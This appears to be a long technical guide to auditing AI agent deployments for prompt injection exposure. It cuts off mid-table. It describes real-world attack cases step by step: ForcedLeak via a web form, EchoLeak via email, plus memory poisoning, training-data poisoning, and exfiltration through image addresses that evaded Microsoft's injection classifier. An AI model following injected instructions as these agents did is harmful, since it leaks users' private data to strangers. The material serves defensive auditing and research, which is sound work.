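# Auditing an LLM agent deployment for prompt injection exposure

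## Prompt injection and the four parts of an audit

Prompt injection is a weakness of applications that use large language models, in which the model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. For instance, a model summarising a web page may carry out an unrelated instruction written in that page. The injection is direct when the text comes from the user, and indirect when it arrives in outside content such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are systems where a model acts by calling functions, known as tools, to do things like send an email or read a file. An injection that steers a tool lets a stranger act with the user's permissions.

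The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, collected examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it. In that example, one person typed the whole prompt. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that an attacker needs no access to the application if he can plant text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated these attacks against Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion engines, and against test applications of their own.

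An audit for prompt injection exposure examines one agent deployment. The auditor looks for open routes from untrusted content to tools that can do damage, not for hostile messages. Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone outside the deployment's control can write or alter.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and the pattern holds for agents generally:

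1. The agent program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's message.
2. The model responds either with a final answer or with a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and values for its parameters.
3. If the model has asked for a tool, the program runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

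The model's context is everything it receives at one step. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model uses a shell tool to run a command that prints the file, and the file's contents are added to the context. Before choosing its next action, the model therefore reads text written by whoever last edited the README, though nobody asked that person for instructions.

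The text also stays in the prompt. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and later turns include the earlier messages and tool calls. Codex keeps this history until the conversation grows too long, then replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what came before. An email that the model reads at its first step can therefore influence a parameter it fills in at its twentieth.

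### Why an email can act as a command

Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight the model should give each one. This weighting is weaker than a boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains the difference using SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a small unit of text) from all the tokens before it. If a recruiter's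 system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model receives the request and the hidden instruction in one stream.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term refers to the confused deputy of classical security, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

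Training helps models resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts the company knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail because the model refuses. But the same post describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email written as an ordinary workplace follow-up. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. That figure comes from one email and one user request, so it can't establish ChatGPT's general failure rate, but it does show that a trained model can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

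OpenAI finds that filters for hostile text usually miss attacks this developed, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background. David C adds that attackers can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. The main reason to audit paths instead of messages is that auditors can't predict the wording of the next attack, but they can check the deployment's configuration for the tools it could reach.

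### MCP servers and skills

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. MCP's architecture page describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent, keeps the full conversation and enforces permissions. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the specification, states that a server supplies a name, a description and an input schema for every tool. The schema lists the tool's parameters and their types. One example in the specification is a weather tool whose schema has a single parameter, the location, which is a string described as "City name or zip code". The model selects the tool and fills in a location, the client sends the call, and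 the server returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

The weather tool also shows how little a schema may restrict. The parameter accepts any string, so only a check inside the server can limit it to real places. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but a careless developer may not comply. An auditor can't assume that the host will make up for a weak server, either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The protocol keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another, but their results all enter the model's context, where text from one server can influence the parameters of a call to another.

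A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic created the format, which Agent Skills now publishes as an open standard. The folder's main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and the instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents in which the main file refers to a second file on filling in forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields. The agent can run that script without loading it into the context, so an auditor could not learn what the script did from a log of what the model read. Anthropic warns that malicious skills can direct the model to send data out, and advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before using it. Attacking an agent through a skill is easier than through a hostile email, because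 an agent follows its skills by design.

### Source, sink, taint and validation

The audit takes its vocabulary from program analysis, the systematic study of what a program can do. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) defines taint analysis as the search for undesirable flows of information from a source to a sink. In SQL injection, the source is the input from a potential attacker and the sink is the database query. According to *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025), an expression at the source attaches a tag, the taint, to a piece of data. The tag spreads with the data through the program, and the analysis checks for it at the sink. The underlying theory is much older than language models. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count among its foundations Denning's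 lattice model of secure information flow (1976) and Sabelfeld and Myers's 2003 work on information flow in programming languages.

For an agent, a source is a point where untrusted content enters, and a sink is an operation that can affect security, such as running a command or sending data out. OpenAI uses the same framing for ChatGPT, in which an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

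Taint analysis also recognises operations that make a flow safe. The most important one here is validation, a check in ordinary code, outside the model, that limits what a parameter may contain. For example, a function can reject every address outside the company. An instruction to the agent to write only to colleagues is not validation, because the model may disregard it.

The analogy with ordinary programs is weaker for the model itself, because the model writes new text without carrying over the tags. *From Prompts to Pwns*, a conference talk by two NVIDIA security specialists (Lynch and Harang, 2025), therefore proposes the rule "Once tainted, always untrusted". An auditor who follows it treats anything the model produces after reading a stranger's text as if the stranger could have written it.

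### The four parts and their product

Lynch and Harang reduce attacks on agents to a single pattern. Untrusted input enters the system, a model that can be manipulated processes it, and the result goes to a tool. The first three parts of the audit follow that sequence, and the fourth is an inventory.

1. Who can write to what the model reads? The auditor lists the input channels, meaning all routes by which content enters the context, whether or not a user asked for it. Web pages and documents are the obvious ones. Lynch and Harang also count memory from earlier sessions, messages from other agents, and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply.
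2. Where does that text go? The auditor follows it into the context and into any memory or summary that feeds a later context, and notes which tools the model can call from each.
3. Which tool parameters can the text set unchecked? For each sink, the auditor reads the code between the model's output and the operation, looking for validation.
4. Which skills and servers has the deployment installed? Each of them can add entries to the other three lists, since a new server brings text of its own as well as new tools.

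To answer the second question, the auditor can ignore the order of steps and assume that any text in a context can influence any tool the model can call from that context. Following every possible sequence of steps would be unmanageable. Lynch and Harang sort agents by how predictable their flows are. In a fixed chain of calls, the whole flow is known in advance, and in a branching design without loops, all of it can still be traced. In a design with loops, such as the agent loop above, the number of paths grows exponentially. Ignoring the order of steps will overstate the danger in places, because much of the text in a context does not affect what the model does, but a finer rule would require the auditor to predict the model's behaviour.

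The result is a table or graph of the paths from sources to sinks that the deployment permits. The graphs that Wang and colleagues survey, by contrast, contain only the paths taken in a single run of an agent. Software can find some of the permitted paths by analyzing code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several programs that do this, including Agent Audit, which combines data-flow analysis of Python agents with checks on credentials, configuration and privileges. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents AgentSecGraph, which collects the dependencies around each sensitive operation it finds. The paper treats such an operation as a starting point for analysis, not as proof of a vulnerability.

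### Exposure, vulnerability and incident

Consider an assistant with access to one mailbox and two tools, one that reads messages and one that sends them. The model fills in the recipient and the text of each message it sends, and no code checks either. The audit's table would begin like this:

| Who can write | How the text enters the context | Parameter it can influence | Check in code | Path |
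|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Result of the reading tool | Recipient | None | Open |
| Anyone who knows the mailbox's address | Result of the reading tool | Message text | None | Open |
| Supplier of the MCP server for mail | Tool descriptions | Recipient and message text | None | Open |

Each row is an exposure, meaning an open path from a source to a sink, whether or not anyone has used it. Together, the first two rows allow the attack that Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* gives as its illustration, in which an email from an unknown sender directs the assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The auditor can establish this from the configuration and the code, without sending any test messages.

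A vulnerability is a path that an attacker can use. To show that one exists, an auditor tests whether some text gets the current model, with its current instructions, to send the mail. These trials give an attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. The 50% that OpenAI reports for the 2025 email is one such rate. An incident is a case in which someone used the path against a real mailbox, and the evidence for it is in the record of tool calls and sent messages.

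The three can change separately. A better-trained model may refuse to follow the hostile email, which reduces the vulnerability but leaves every row of the table unchanged. If the deployer instead adds code that accepts only colleagues' addresses as recipients, the assistant can't send messages to outside addresses, whatever the model does. The code doesn't restrict the message text, so a stranger might still get the assistant to send a colleague a false request in the user's name.

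How much exposure to accept is a matter of judgement. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's mail should not be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from answering strangers, which may be the task the user wanted it for. The Frontier Model Forum suggests narrower limits, such as reading mail only from trusted senders or sending only to approved recipients, and concedes that these too can make an agent less useful.

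A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a path is safe, especially if the deployment keeps poor logs. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and the failed tool calls may be the first visible sign of an attack.

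## Input channels: a Salesforce web form and an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

The first part of the audit lists the agent's input channels. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated one attack in which the hostile text came from a company's own customer database and another in which it came from the user's own mailbox. A list of only outside sources, such as web pages and uploaded documents, would probably have missed both.

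### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, which can work with the records in a company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce, named it ForcedLeak and notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Web-to-Lead puts a form on a website and saves each submission as a sales lead. The outsiders who fill in such forms include conference attendees (SecurityWeek, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*).

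The attack took five steps:

1. The attacker filled in the form and put instructions for the agent in its Description field. According to the data-security company Varonis, this field accepts up to 42,000 characters, enough for long instructions that resemble ordinary business text.
2. Salesforce saved the submission as a lead in the CRM.
3. An employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, and the whole description entered the model's context.
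4. The model carried out the employee's request and the stranger's instructions together. As Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, shows, the instructions had it look up the leads' email addresses and add an image to its reply, with those email addresses inside the image's web address.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and in doing so sent the data to the attacker's server.

Salesforce's content security policy, which limits the domains a browser may load content from, was meant to prevent the last step by blocking images from unknown servers. But according to Varonis, the policy's list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired, so an attacker could take over the domain and receive the data there.

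The inventory needs a row for the Description field of a lead, with "anyone who can open the web form" as the writer. A row for "CRM records" would be too coarse, because employees write some fields of a lead and strangers write others. An auditor who asked which external sources this agent reads might well have been told that there were none, because the text strangers submit is stored in the company's own CRM.

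Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes a Salesforce spokesperson as saying that the company has released patches to stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses. The patches address how data leaves, but a company that keeps its web form online still lets strangers write into records that its agent reads, so the form's row stays in the inventory after the patch.

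### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work data, including email. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches for stored passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. The user doesn't choose the passages.

Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in this design in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, describes an attack that needed only one email. The attacker sent it and waited for the recipient to ask Copilot something. If the search retrieved the email as relevant, its text entered the context alongside the recipient's private data, and the model followed the instructions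 in it. The reply then contained an image whose address carried some of that data, and the recipient's client loaded the image automatically.

The press called this a "zero-click" attack because the recipient never had to open the email or click a link. The recipient did have to ask Copilot a question, but it could be an ordinary one about something else.

Microsoft had a classifier to detect injection attempts in incoming text and another step to remove links from replies. Reddy and Gujral report that the attack got past both. An auditor who had marked the path as closed because of the classifier would have been wrong, so the inventory lists a channel even when it is filtered.

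The row that would have caught EchoLeak describes the mailbox as a store that Copilot searches. Anyone who knows the address can write to it, and Copilot inserts passages from it whenever they match a question, even if nobody has opened the message. A list of external sources may include email but still miss this, because it suggests that a person decides to read a message, for example by opening it or asking the assistant to summarise it.

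Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, calls the flaw "AI command injection". Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's copy of the entry gives Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and has only a dash in the version field. Copilot is a hosted service, so customers have no version number to compare with the entry. The inventory needs to record whether Copilot searches incoming mail, which customers can find out from their own settings.

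### Building the inventory

An auditor can find both channels by working backwards from the model's context. The auditor takes the complete prompts from several ordinary runs, divides them into pieces, and identifies which part of the program added each piece and who could have written the text. If a piece came from a database or a search index, the auditor checks what writes to that source, and continues until reaching a person. For Agentforce, this leads from the prompt to the Description field of the lead record, and from there to a public web form. A few runs won't trigger every channel, so the auditor also has to read the configuration to find the others.

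Each row needs three facts about its channel: who can write to it, whether a user must act before the text arrives, and how the text enters the context. The table below gives these facts for seven common kinds of channel. A real inventory would name the particular mailbox, field or file.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Must a user act? | How it enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Author of the page, message or file that the tool reads, and operator of the server that returns it | Only to start the task, since the model chooses the tool | The program appends the output to the prompt |
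| Automatic retrieval | Anyone who can add an item to the searched store, for example by sending an email | Only to ask a question that happens to match | The program inserts passages before the model answers |
| Stored records with outside authors | Customers, job applicants and anyone else who can submit a form | Usually to ask about the record | A database query returns the field with the rest of the record |
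| Files loaded at start | Anyone who can change the project folder, including an agent that ran earlier | Only to start the agent | The program copies the file into the first prompt |
| Error messages and logs | Anyone whose requests the system logs | To ask about a fault, or not at all if an alert starts the agent | The log arrives as a tool result or as the text of the alert |
| Image and file metadata | Whoever created or last saved the file | Usually to open or upload the file | A converter extracts titles, captions and properties along with the main text |
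| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, and anyone whose text that agent has read | Often not at all | The message arrives like one from a user, or as a tool result |

Installed skills and the tool descriptions from MCP servers also bring text into the context, and the fourth part of the audit covers them. If the agent has long-term memory, the table should include it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which entries get into memory, and the auditor needs a row for each one the deployment has.

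Attackers can write to some stores that only the user seems able to change, such as the browsing history. The security firm Zenity tested five AI browsers and browser assistants and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* recounts that Zenity's researchers planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. They also falsified the browsing history by having a hostile website move rapidly through a series of addresses, so that the history showed visits the user had never chosen to make. All the tested browsers were susceptible. An assistant that summarises the history therefore reads a record that any visited website can add to.

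A file in the agent's own working folder can have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes research by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents that run automatically on software repositories. He found that when several stages of an automated job in OpenAI's Codex share a folder, a later stage treats what an earlier stage left there as trusted context. The earlier stage may have been reading a stranger's bug report when it wrote the file, so the "who can write" column for that file should include everyone who could influence the earlier stage.

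Logs often contain text from outside the company, which is easy to overlook because the company's own software writes them. A web server, for instance, records the addresses that visitors request, and a visitor can request any address. An agent that investigates errors will read those lines. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a monthly digest, lists fake diagnostic events among the means attackers now use against agents connected to third-party services.

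For messages, the writer column should record what the program checks about the sender. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that both their owners and other people could reach through email and the chat service Discord. When someone in a shared channel took another person's display name, one agent, Ash, noticed because the underlying user ID didn't match. The same trick worked when the impostor opened a new private channel, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. The correct entry for that private channel would have been "anyone who can contact the agent and choose a display name", not "the owner".

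The "must a user act?" column helps the auditor decide which channels to deal with first. An attacker can choose when to act through a channel that needs no user action, but has to wait if an employee must first ask about a particular record. A required user action is still a poor reason to drop a row. In ForcedLeak, that action was an employee asking about a new sales lead, which is what the company had installed the agent for.

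### Images and links as outputs

ForcedLeak and EchoLeak also show that data can leave a deployment without a tool that sends mail or calls a web service. In both attacks, the model wrote an image address into its answer, and the program that displayed the answer had to request the image from the server named in that address. The request included the rest of the address, so any data the model had put there reached the server. An auditor who looks for ways out only in the list of tools would miss this one. The log of tool calls wouldn't contain the request either, because it happens after the model has finished.

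A link in a reply works almost the same way, except that somebody has to click it. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that attacks which hide data in a link's address had already turned up in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant whose only tool is document search can meet all three conditions if its chat window displays images.

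Meged's work on coding agents adds public comment threads. In his test, a stranger submits a proposed code change with a bug report in its description. The agent reads the report, takes commands from it, gets approval to run them because they look harmless, and posts the results on the thread. This exposed secrets when he tried it against Anthropic's own repository. Anthropic patched each variant he reported and paid him for it. Meged told Help Net Security that in the final round he was still recovering secrets without any outbound connection to an attacker. He says that approving a safe-looking command and publishing the output by default are each reasonable on their own, and that the flaw lies in combining them.

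The inventory therefore needs a second table, for outputs. For the three kinds above it would look like this:

| Output | What can carry data | Must a user act? | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The image's address | No, the display program loads it | Owner of any server the program may load images from |
| Link in a reply | The link's address | Yes, by clicking | Owner of the linked server |
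| Comment on a public thread | The text of the comment | Not if the agent posts automatically | Anyone who can read the thread |

The auditor traces the model's answer to the program that displays or publishes it, then checks whether that program turns text into images or links and which domains it may contact. Those domains need to be checked against current registrations, because a list that was safe when written can become unsafe when a domain on it expires, as happened at Salesforce. The simplest fix is to stop the program from loading images from outside the company. Users lose some charts and logos, but for most assistants that is a small loss compared with leaving a way for data to leak.

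### Injections on the public web

Researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak and EchoLeak, so neither shows how often an agent meets hostile text in normal use. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common injections are on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude pages that only discuss the subject, such as tutorials and news articles. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts. That is about eight in every million pages searched.

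Two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, supplied further cases and brought the total to 15,387. Most of these injections had little to do with stealing data. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by aim, and some had more than one:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
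| Overriding the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting data | 13 |

Much of this comes from website owners who don't want AI systems collecting their content. A typical disruptive injection asks for random or endless output. That could still spoil an agent's work, but the 13 attempts to extract data, less than 0.1% of the total, are closer to the main concern of an audit.

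Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material that outside contributors had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users. Treating a page's main text as safe and only the comments as suspect would therefore miss nearly all of the injections. A list of approved sites helps only if the auditor has reason to trust the people who run them.

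About 70% of the 15,387 injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as page metadata, code comments and HTTP headers. Many of the others were hidden by tricks such as matching the text colour to the background. An employee who checks the page by eye will usually see nothing wrong. The injections also tend to last. Of the pages with an available copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

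The way an agent converts a page affects what the model receives, which is one reason for the inventory's last column. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text, 1.1% in HTML code and 0.2% in the server's full response. The researchers suggest that plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The rates for the longer formats are low partly because the models often failed to produce a usable answer; 25.8% of the attempts with full responses ended in an error. Smaller models were the most susceptible, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

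These rates are for summaries by a model without tools, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to take a harmful action. The count of injections is a minimum, because the search looked for known phrases in text and would miss new wording, other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl covers only the public web, not mailboxes or customer records, so the study doesn't show how often attackers use the channels behind EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Even a search of those records for known phrases might have missed ForcedLeak, because the text Willison quotes reads as a series of questions and requests.

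Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. The low initial level of injections is therefore a weak reason to leave web pages out of the inventory, especially for an agent that reads thousands of them.

### Four attacks from July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, describes four attacks on AI systems that separate teams published within about ten days in July. It argues that the attacks share one flaw. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, connects them to the lethal trifecta. All four appeared after ForcedLeak and EchoLeak, so they are a reasonable test of an inventory based on those two cases, and the inventory covers some of them better than others.

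The inventory works best on MemGhost, an attack on long-term memory. The attacker sends an email containing false instructions, the agent saves them, and they influence its later work. Callahan reports in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* that the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time and that every defence the researchers tested failed. The inventory would have one row for the email and another for the memory, and the memory row would list the sender of any email as someone who might be able to write to it.

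The attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, is harder to classify. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks. The assistant then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The other extension must already be able to run code on the claude.ai website, and it can't supply its own wording. Anthropic had limited outside callers to the built-in tasks in May (The Hacker News, 2026), but the faked click still worked in the version current in July. The user has to approve the task by default, but no approval request appears in "Act without asking" mode.

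The inventory would have listed the emails, documents and calendar entries, since outsiders can write to all of them, but it would probably have had the wrong entry under "must a user act?". An auditor who tried the product would see that a task starts with a click and write "yes", although the program never checked that a person had clicked. The column should record what the code verifies. The inventory should also have a row for the deployment's own start button, listing every program that can trigger it as a possible user.

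The attack on model training falls outside the inventory. Katie Paxton-Fear and her colleagues altered an openly available model with a handful of malicious training examples. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) puts the number at ten and the cost at under $100, while Vedomosti reports fewer than ten. The altered model wrote insecure code but otherwise seemed to work normally. This isn't prompt injection by the definition used here, because the behaviour is already in the model and no hostile text has to enter the context. Constantin's single flaw fits this case only loosely. An auditor whose client runs a downloaded model should still record where it came from, alongside the skills and servers.

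The remaining study, *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* by the security firm PromptArmor, tracked connectors, the links through which Claude and ChatGPT reach other companies' services, for six weeks. The changes included new tools, new instructions for the model, wider permissions and new abilities to write data. Nine minutes is the average across all the connectors tracked, so any single connector changes far less often. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in the finding because it offers to track such changes. Even so, an inventory that was complete on Monday may lack a channel by Friday, even if the company has installed nothing. Each connector's row in the inventory therefore needs the date of the last check and a copy of what the connector offered that day, so that the next auditor can see what has changed.

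## Content flows: following untrusted text through a model

The second part of the audit follows untrusted text after it enters the context. Programmers have long had tools for tracing data through ordinary software, but these tools can't follow data once a language model rewrites it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that tries to reconstruct the data's path from an agent's logs. The paper compares it with FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead puts strict labels on data.

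### Why taint tracking stops at the model

Suppose an auditor adds a harmless marker, "marker-4417", to a supplier's web page, which says that deliveries now take six weeks. An agent reads the page and writes to a colleague, "The supplier needs six weeks." A search of outgoing messages for the marker finds nothing because the agent left it out of its summary, even though the supplier's claim reached the colleague and may affect what she orders.

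A conventional taint tracker, such as TaintDroid for Android phones, follows data by tagging it rather than by searching for text. It can pass the tags along because it observes each step in which the program copies, trims or joins data. A model computes every word of the message from the whole context, with no separate step that copies "six weeks" from the page, so the tracker can't determine which words should inherit the tag.

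*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to handle untrusted text that passes through a model. An analysis can treat the model's output as clean, which loses every flow, or give the output the labels of all the inputs. The second method never loses a flow, but it also labels output that the labelled input did not influence.

### Three kinds of flow

Cai and colleagues define three kinds of flow and illustrate each with an agent built on open-source software.

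In explicit content propagation, the source's content appears in the parameters of the sink call, either word for word or reworded. In one example, GPT Researcher, an agent that writes reports from web pages, reads a page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in new wording. Its report describes the patient's cancer treatment without quoting the note, so a search for exact strings would miss the leak.

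In implicit control influence, the source changes which tool the model calls, or whether it calls one, but its content doesn't appear in the call. The example is an agent on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, that normally searches the web and then runs code. A planted search result describes a new procedure, and the agent sends its research to an outside server instead. This example doesn't fully fit the definition, because the server's address was in the search result and reappears in the call. A clearer example would be an assistant that escalates a complaint because the customer called it urgent, in a call that might contain only a ticket number from the company's own database.

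In asynchronous provenance reuse, the agent stores untrusted content and uses it in a later session. For example, an agent using the Mem0 memory system saves a document containing a revenue forecast. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the document and includes the forecast. The later session's log shows only that the agent read its own notes.

Memory is a route, so it can combine with either of the other kinds. The retrieved text may appear in the later call or only influence it. The forecast contains no instruction, so this example is a data leak and not a prompt injection, but the MemGhost attack showed that an instruction can take the same route. Through a memory store, a stranger can influence every later session that reads from it, including sessions in which the agent reads nothing from outside.

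### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a flow

NeuroTaint examines finished runs, so it can't block a tool call. The user lists which tools count as sources and sinks. NeuroTaint builds a graph from the logs with a node for each tool call. Each node records the call's parameters, its session and the labels of any sources involved. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves that text.

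The graph shows which sources could have influenced a sink. To decide whether one did, NeuroTaint applies up to five tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. It looks in the sink's parameters for a random marker that it added to the source's output.
2. It compares the wording. It finds the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 is enough, which for a 40-word message would mean six words.
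3. It compares the meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity score must reach 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits the source into passages and compares each one separately, because a short instruction has little effect on the score of a long page.
5. If it still has no match, it considers whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

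For the fifth test, NeuroTaint replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a statement that the search found nothing relevant, and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. If the call would disappear, the source influenced it. One example in the paper describes querying the agent again, but the printed prompt has a separate model compare the two histories and predict what the agent would do. Cai and colleagues note that the confidence score in the answer is the model's own estimate, not a calibrated probability.

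An auditor with a test copy of the deployment can actually do the rerun, replacing the sinks with stand-ins that record calls without executing them. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. If the agent forwards a message in nine of ten runs with the original email and in none of ten with the neutral one, the email's content very probably affected the result.

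If the user asked for a reply to an email, the agent can't reply to a blank one, and replacing the whole email with neutral text would make an honest reply look like the result of an attack. Replacing only the suspicious passage avoids this.

Copies can make the test fail. Xu and colleagues prove that if a prompt contains interchangeable copies of some content, removing one copy has no effect on the output, even when the content determines it. In their experiments, they scored how well removing a passage distinguished content the model had used from unrelated text, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Scores were between 92.9 and 96.6 without copies, and between 54.0 and 68.8 with two extra copies in the prompt. Email threads contain many copies because replies quote earlier messages. An auditor should therefore replace every copy at once, including any in memory.

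### What to log

NeuroTaint needs more than a list of tool calls. The table lists what a deployment would have to keep for this kind of tracing, including a few items needed only for the real rerun.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every tool call, with all parameters and the full result | Finding sources and sinks and comparing their text |
| User messages and the model's reasoning traces | Reconstructing the context in which the model chose a tool |
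| Every write to memory and every retrieval, with an identifier for the item | Connecting a later session to the original source |
| Session and agent identifiers, with times | Putting events from several logs in order |
| Standing instructions, tool descriptions and model version | Repeating the run under the same conditions |
| Refused calls, with the reason given to the model | Finding information that the model learned from a refusal |

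If a provider withholds reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, the deployer can't supply all of NeuroTaint's expected inputs. The deployer must also keep logs for as long as the agent keeps its memory. A company that deletes logs after 30 days but lets its agent keep notes for a year won't be able to trace most of those notes to their source.

The last row comes from *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), which describes a flow that both labels and source-removal tests can miss. When a system refuses a call, the refusal may reveal that a protected record exists, and the model can pass this on in a later message even though it never read the record. Chinaei's system records refusals and links the log entries with hashes, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Few of the systems Wang and colleagues surveyed report any such protection. Without it, an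 attacker who reaches the logs could remove the evidence.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled flows from source to sink, so they built one, TaintBench. It contains 400 scenarios, 20 on each of 20 agent frameworks. Half are meant to contain a flow, and the rest have none, though many of those include both a source and a sink. The agents used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took the majority result.

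NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its recall (the share of real flows it found) was 0.935, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.921. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928. The FIDES baseline found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.522.

| Type of scenario | Flow? | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES baseline |
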